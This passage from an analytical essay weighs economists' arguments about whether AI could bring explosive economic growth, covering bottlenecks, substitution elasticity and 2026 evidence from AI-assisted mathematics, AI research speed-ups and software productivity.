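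His own experience shows why savings can be small. He has dictated with speech-recognition software since the 1990s, when he developed trouble with his hands. A recent version is advertised as 99% accurate, but the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter. Checking is the slow step, and it limits the gain even on a task that the software does almost perfectly. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities. His forecast is therefore about a decade without such systems, and we can learn little from it about an economy with AI workers.

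### Experiments, materials and rules

Clancy and Besiroglu debate whether growth would become explosive if AI could do most or all human tasks, a premise Acemoglu doubts. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65% if such systems arrive, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

Clancy's best argument is that something similar has already happened. Firms could build as many cranes, industrial robots and computers as they liked, and the workers these machines replaced moved to other jobs, but growth stayed near 2% a year. He also points out that as wages rose, firms had more and more reason to automate the remaining work. They also spent more on research, but growth still did not speed up.

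Besiroglu replied that each earlier machine took over a small part of production, and that engineers had to design it and reorganise work around it. An AI able to do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once, and its developers could improve it partly by buying more computing power. Clancy answered that the computing power used to train AI had already grown about 100-million-fold in a decade without speeding up economic growth. That is a weak test of Besiroglu's argument, because the AI systems trained in that decade could not yet replace most workers.

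Besiroglu's strongest argument is that output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if AI never learned a quarter of all tasks. In the worked example, unlimited output on the other three-quarters raises total output sixteenfold, which would mean growth of more than 30% a year if spread over ten years. To rule out explosive growth, a sceptic has to show that AI will be unable to do many tasks, or that automation will take most of a century.

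Clancy argues that "a billion little bottlenecks" would stretch the process out. Some jobs need scarce materials or robots that may not exist. Others have no written record to train on, so an AI might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. Crops take a season to grow, and people have limited time to watch films. Some audiences will pay to see a human performer. He thinks these obstacles would together prevent explosive growth, though no single one would. Industries without such obstacles might improve explosively, but their products might then become so cheap that they count for little in total output.

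Research has its own bottlenecks, because scientists have to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and eighteen months of waiting for results. Even if AI made the thinking instant, the project would still take eighteen months, so discovery would speed up by only a third. Besiroglu replies that AI could cut the waiting too. Engineers who now launch one rocket, study why it exploded and try again a year later could launch a hundred designs at once. AI could also plan more informative experiments and replace some experiments with simulations, for example by predicting which drugs are toxic.

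Clancy calls these replies speculative, and they apply much better to some fields than to others. Launching many rockets at once helps engineers choose among designs, but enrolling ten times as many patients in a trial does not reveal a drug's five-year effects any sooner. Simulations help most where scientists already know the underlying laws, as in much of chip and car design, and least where they are still looking for those laws.

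Besiroglu thinks a scarce material can limit growth only if it is vital, has no substitute even with advanced technology, and cannot be supplied in even ten times the current quantity. Erdil and Besiroglu apply similar reasoning to energy and land. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up land covers about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could grow almost seventyfold before habitable land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. So land and energy would allow a burst of explosive growth but could not sustain it for many decades.

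Regulation could hold growth down for longer. Drug makers need clinical trials, builders need planning permission, and doctors and lawyers need licences. Erdil and Besiroglu expect competition between countries to weaken any attempt to hold AI back. They cite England's bans on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Despite the bans, smugglers carried English technology abroad from the 1780s until the government repealed the rules in the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading between countries, but it is poor evidence about rules inside a country, such as the licensing laws that professions have successfully defended for generations.

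Automation might create a new bottleneck by reducing the supply of experts. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy where beginners work beside experts to learn skills that nobody can write down. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output at once, but if fewer beginners then work with the best experts, good practice spreads more slowly and growth can fall.

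### Large models as a technology like writing or markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the assumption, common in this debate, that the systems behind today's chatbots are becoming a kind of worker. They compare large models to writing and print, which give people access to what others know, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense scattered information into something usable. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them understands the whole economy, and a language model similarly sums up a vast body of human text. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

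Farrell and colleagues do not forecast growth. They expect large models to affect productivity by helping some workers and replacing others, and they stress that print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the transformations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If they are right, large models belong with writing, print and computers, whose record suggests a level effect rather than a lasting rise in growth. Their best case for a lasting rise is science, which they say depended on the new cultural technologies of its time, such as journals and peer review. Large models might find connections between fields that no individual could see. But Farrell and colleagues also note that such models are most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in new ones, and research deals largely with new situations.

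The comparison fits chatbots better than agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and, unlike a library catalogue, can run experiments. Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial systems could in principle learn to investigate the world as people do, but in early 2025 they judged all such systems very far from doing so. AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Whether an AI system is a tool or a worker depends on its ability to choose a problem, test an answer and correct itself without a person's help, not on where its knowledge came from. Human engineers also learn most of what they know from other people's writing.

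### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the claim that AI systems would then improve themselves until they were vastly more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad argues that claims of such rapid growth need extraordinary evidence, and that their supporters have offered mostly suggestive possibilities.

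One of his arguments applies the workshop example to software. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest can't be shortened, the program becomes only ten times faster. By estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu quote, the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled every 9 to 16 months, so a tenfold gain equals about two and a half to four and a half years of past progress. A gain of that size would matter, but it would fall far short of an intelligence explosion.

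Thorstad also argues that ideas for improving AI will get harder to find, as they have in other fields. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Most economic models of a software explosion already include this effect, as he acknowledges, and his examples from medicine, farming and chips do not show how strong it is in software.

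Thorstad argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Whether gains look linear depends on the units, though. Chess ratings are built so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

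Thorstad's argument does not refute the case for explosive economic growth, because cheap copies of a system no cleverer than an average worker could raise output enormously. He says the economic claims are more modest and deserve serious consideration. His argument mainly concerns how soon AI would overcome the remaining bottlenecks, since systems that stop getting cleverer would take longer to master the hardest tasks.

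### How easily tasks can replace one another

The sides disagree most about σ, because small changes in it make very large differences to output. The table shows how much output rises if 90% of tasks can be done in unlimited quantities.

| σ | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

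Jones and Tonetti use a central value of 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a study of the American economy, and consider values below about one third, such as Jones and Tonetti's, implausible. Values that low would prevent huge gains.

Both sides rely on estimates of a different quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from a review of many studies, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that these figures set an upper limit for σ, because firms give some of people's tasks to machines when machines get cheaper. In the data this looks like easy substitution, even if no task can make up for a shortage of another. If this is right, the upper part of Erdil and Besiroglu's range is too high.

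If σ were above 1, firms would spend a growing share of their income on computing as it became cheaper. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This suggests that σ is below 1 for computing, but not whether it is closer to 0.3 or 0.8.

Over several decades, people find ways around slow tasks. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with satellite-guided tractors. Jones and Tonetti treat each new method as a better way of doing the same task, so in their model it counts as automation and leaves σ unchanged. Someone who measured only the long-run outcome would conclude that tasks are easy to replace. Part of the dispute about σ is therefore about how quickly people or AI systems would invent such methods for the remaining tasks.

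*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a single fixed number, σ, for how easily AI and human work can replace each other, though according to its documentation the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time. All the estimates of σ come from economies in which people still did a large share of the work. Nobody has measured it in an economy where machines do nine-tenths of what people do now, the case that forecasts of explosive growth depend on.

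## What AI has done to research and output so far

Machines now do most of the hardest intellectual work in parts of mathematics, though nobody has seen an economy in which they do nine-tenths of all work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

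Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he chose which directions to explore, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments and took on more of the work over time. In the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he had joined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right place to try them on the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He does not yet understand all of the proof, so Claude can hardly have been just a tool for writing down his ideas.

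In two other cases people seem to have contributed less. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, which the company published on 2 December in five pages signed by Claude. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits quantum computers' speed advantage over ordinary ones in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. The Quantum Insider reports that the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run.

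Mathematicians have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, according to Hindustan Times. The change was sudden. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, could find only three such solutions from 2026 on five well-known lists of open problems. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) called this finding weak evidence of acceleration.

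These systems look more like additional researchers in the idea production function than like better equipment for existing ones. But people still decided which questions to ask, and a separate program checked the answers. Some of the reasoning may also be less novel than one would expect from the results. Mathematicians who studied OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis found many familiar ideas that nobody had combined before.

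### AI research at the AI companies

A supply of artificial thinkers would matter most if it produced better artificial thinkers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published one measure of this in November. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well its models predict the next piece of text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of writing. The measure is

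loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction. OpenAI's test text is its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data.

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
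| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

No text is perfectly predictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and a small drop can remove much of the avoidable error. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, but if it were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable error.

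METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under the usual rules relating loss to computing power, the decline should have slowed. However, the sevenfold figure is large in part because the loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became much more capable. Their progress came from later training, especially in step-by-step reasoning, which this measure doesn't capture. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss.

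OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. On that account, AI is already helping to improve AI but is not yet the main source of the gains. OpenAI adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and that a burst of advances in pretraining like the one in mathematics is conceivable as soon as 2027.

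Evidence from Anthropic suggests AI has played a larger role. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic's progress without that help would be about 1.2 times its old pace. The company removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. OpenAI's estimate may be smaller partly because it covers only pretraining.

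People still do much of the work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring a training run but only 25% of attempts at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents can do at least as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about two-thirds more productive.

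A one-time gain of that size, or even a doubling, would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. A lasting increase in growth depends on whether each better model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. METR found no sign of a slowdown, but the faster progress at Anthropic has lasted only about a year.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the most dramatic readings of this evidence. He compares well-known forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His data suggest that the gap between solving test problems and replacing researchers is larger than many forecasters assumed, though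 they don't show that progress has stopped.

### When a computer can check the answer

Quick, reliable checking lets people use an AI system that is usually wrong. Suppose one in a thousand attempts at a proof succeeds. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99%, and a program like Lean can find a correct one at little cost. If each attempt needed a $1 million laboratory experiment instead, the same search would cost $5 billion. Developers can also use automatic checks to train a model, rewarding it whenever its answer passes.

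Software security has the same advantage, because a researcher can test whether an attack works by running it. METR found that reports of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) rose sharply in 2026. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39.

But METR saw no clear speed-up in seven series that track improvements in algorithms, most of which are also easy to score. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. So ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on AI for finding vulnerabilities than on AI for improving algorithms, that some kinds of problem may be harder for models, or that AI companies may be keeping better algorithms secret.

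In a direct comparison on one of the seven series, the NanoGPT speedrun, people made progress more cheaply than AI models did at the time. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spent about $2,500 of work on each 1% improvement. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same task, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. The estimate for people is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the test included the cost of failed experiments, a cost that mostly doesn't arise in mathematics.

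Most science has no single score for measuring success. METR notes that biologists, chemists and physicists usually judge one another's work by its quality, which nobody can test automatically. A model may propose a plausible mechanism for a disease in seconds, but somebody still has to find out whether it is true. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

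The published literature up to the middle of 2026 gives little sign of a general speed-up either. Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) analysed papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. The number of papers grew fastest in AI itself. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022. These counts predate the wave of solved problems that began in September. Counting theorems also gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a minor lemma.

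### From code to finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was usable, but not that customers got twice as much from it, because writing code is only one step in producing software.

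According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The task model can account for the gap between a 180% gain in coding and a 30% gain in releases. Suppose that writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while nothing else changed. Each release would then take 77% as much work, so the same people could make 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the gain would be only 56%, because designing, reviewing and deciding what to build would take as long as before. The 36% share was not measured but chosen to fit the 30% gain.

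Downloads also depend on users' time and interest, which are scarce, so developers can publish a third more apps without users installing a third more. A similar gap appears in security, where one database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had used. That gap may shrink, because some attacks come to light months later.

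Counting lines of code also exaggerates the productivity gain at the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to a note on METR's site, the figure still implies a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers. In a March test described in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests.

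### Spending on AI and gains from AI

None of this has visibly raised world growth, which is still about 3% a year. AI companies are growing extremely fast, but from a small base. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion by July 2026. That is little more than 0.1% of world output in 2019, which was about $87 trillion at the prices of the time, according to the World Bank.

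Revenue is also a poor measure of extra output. If a firm pays $1 million for coding agents and produces the same software with fewer programmers, the agents' revenue replaces wages and adds nothing to total output. On the other hand, Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from free models probably keeps prices below the value customers receive.

Revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Total growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if a company with revenue of 75 triples each year and one with 25 grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.75-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second.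 If the current pace continued, it would soon be visible in the wider economy. Two years of eightfold growth from $100 billion would bring revenue to $6.4 trillion, about 7% of world output in 2019.

Investment in data centres can raise growth before anyone gains from using them, because national accounts count a data centre as output when it is built, whether or not it later proves useful. Suppose a country that produces 100 a year raises its spending on data centres from 1 to 2 and then keeps it at 2. Growth is one percentage point higher in the first year and no higher in the next. If half the extra spending goes on imported equipment, the first year's gain is only half a point. A rise in American growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made the firms that use it more productive.

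TFP does not count extra equipment as progress, which partly solves this problem, but for the same reason it could miss a new regime. If growth came from adding AI workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with constant technology, statisticians would probably record those workers as equipment, and TFP would stay flat however fast output grew. A better test would be whether output other than data centres and chips, such as houses, medicines and transport, grows faster.

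### How the forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of prediction, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that level by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

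A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that the METR team also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

This record is a good reason to distrust claims that a particular AI ability is decades away. It is much weaker evidence about economic growth, because most of these predictions concerned test scores and revenue. The economists' forecasts for output cover ten years or more, so data from 2026 can hardly distinguish between them. World growth of about 3% is consistent with both Acemoglu's forecast of a small gain over a decade and a model in which growth takes off after 2030. It is evidence against the view that capable models alone would raise growth at once.

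### What a new regime would look like

The next few years should give clearer evidence, provided that people watch how the gains spread as well as how large they are.

| Series | AI as a very good tool | AI as the start of a new regime |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | Rises to two or three times the old pace, then falls back | Keeps rising even when companies stop adding staff and chips faster |
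| Discoveries | Stay concentrated where computers can check answers | Speed up in medicine, materials and engineering too |
| Software | Code grows much faster than releases and use | Releases and use grow about as fast as code |
| World output | Grows perhaps a point faster for a decade | Grows faster than in the 1960s, and still faster in each later period |

The evidence so far mostly matches the middle column. The strongest exceptions are the mathematical proofs and METR's findings at Anthropic, where AI seems to have taken over part of the thinking rather than just supporting it.

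A faster regime would probably show up in AI research years before it appeared in world output. World growth reached nearly 6% a year in the 1960s, by De Long's figures, so a few years at 5% would not show that a new regime had begun. Neither would a rebound from a recession, or a boom like the American one of 1995 to 2004. But if output outside the AI industry grew by 6% one year, 9% the next and 13% the year after, without a recession to recover from, the change would be too large to mistake for such a boom.
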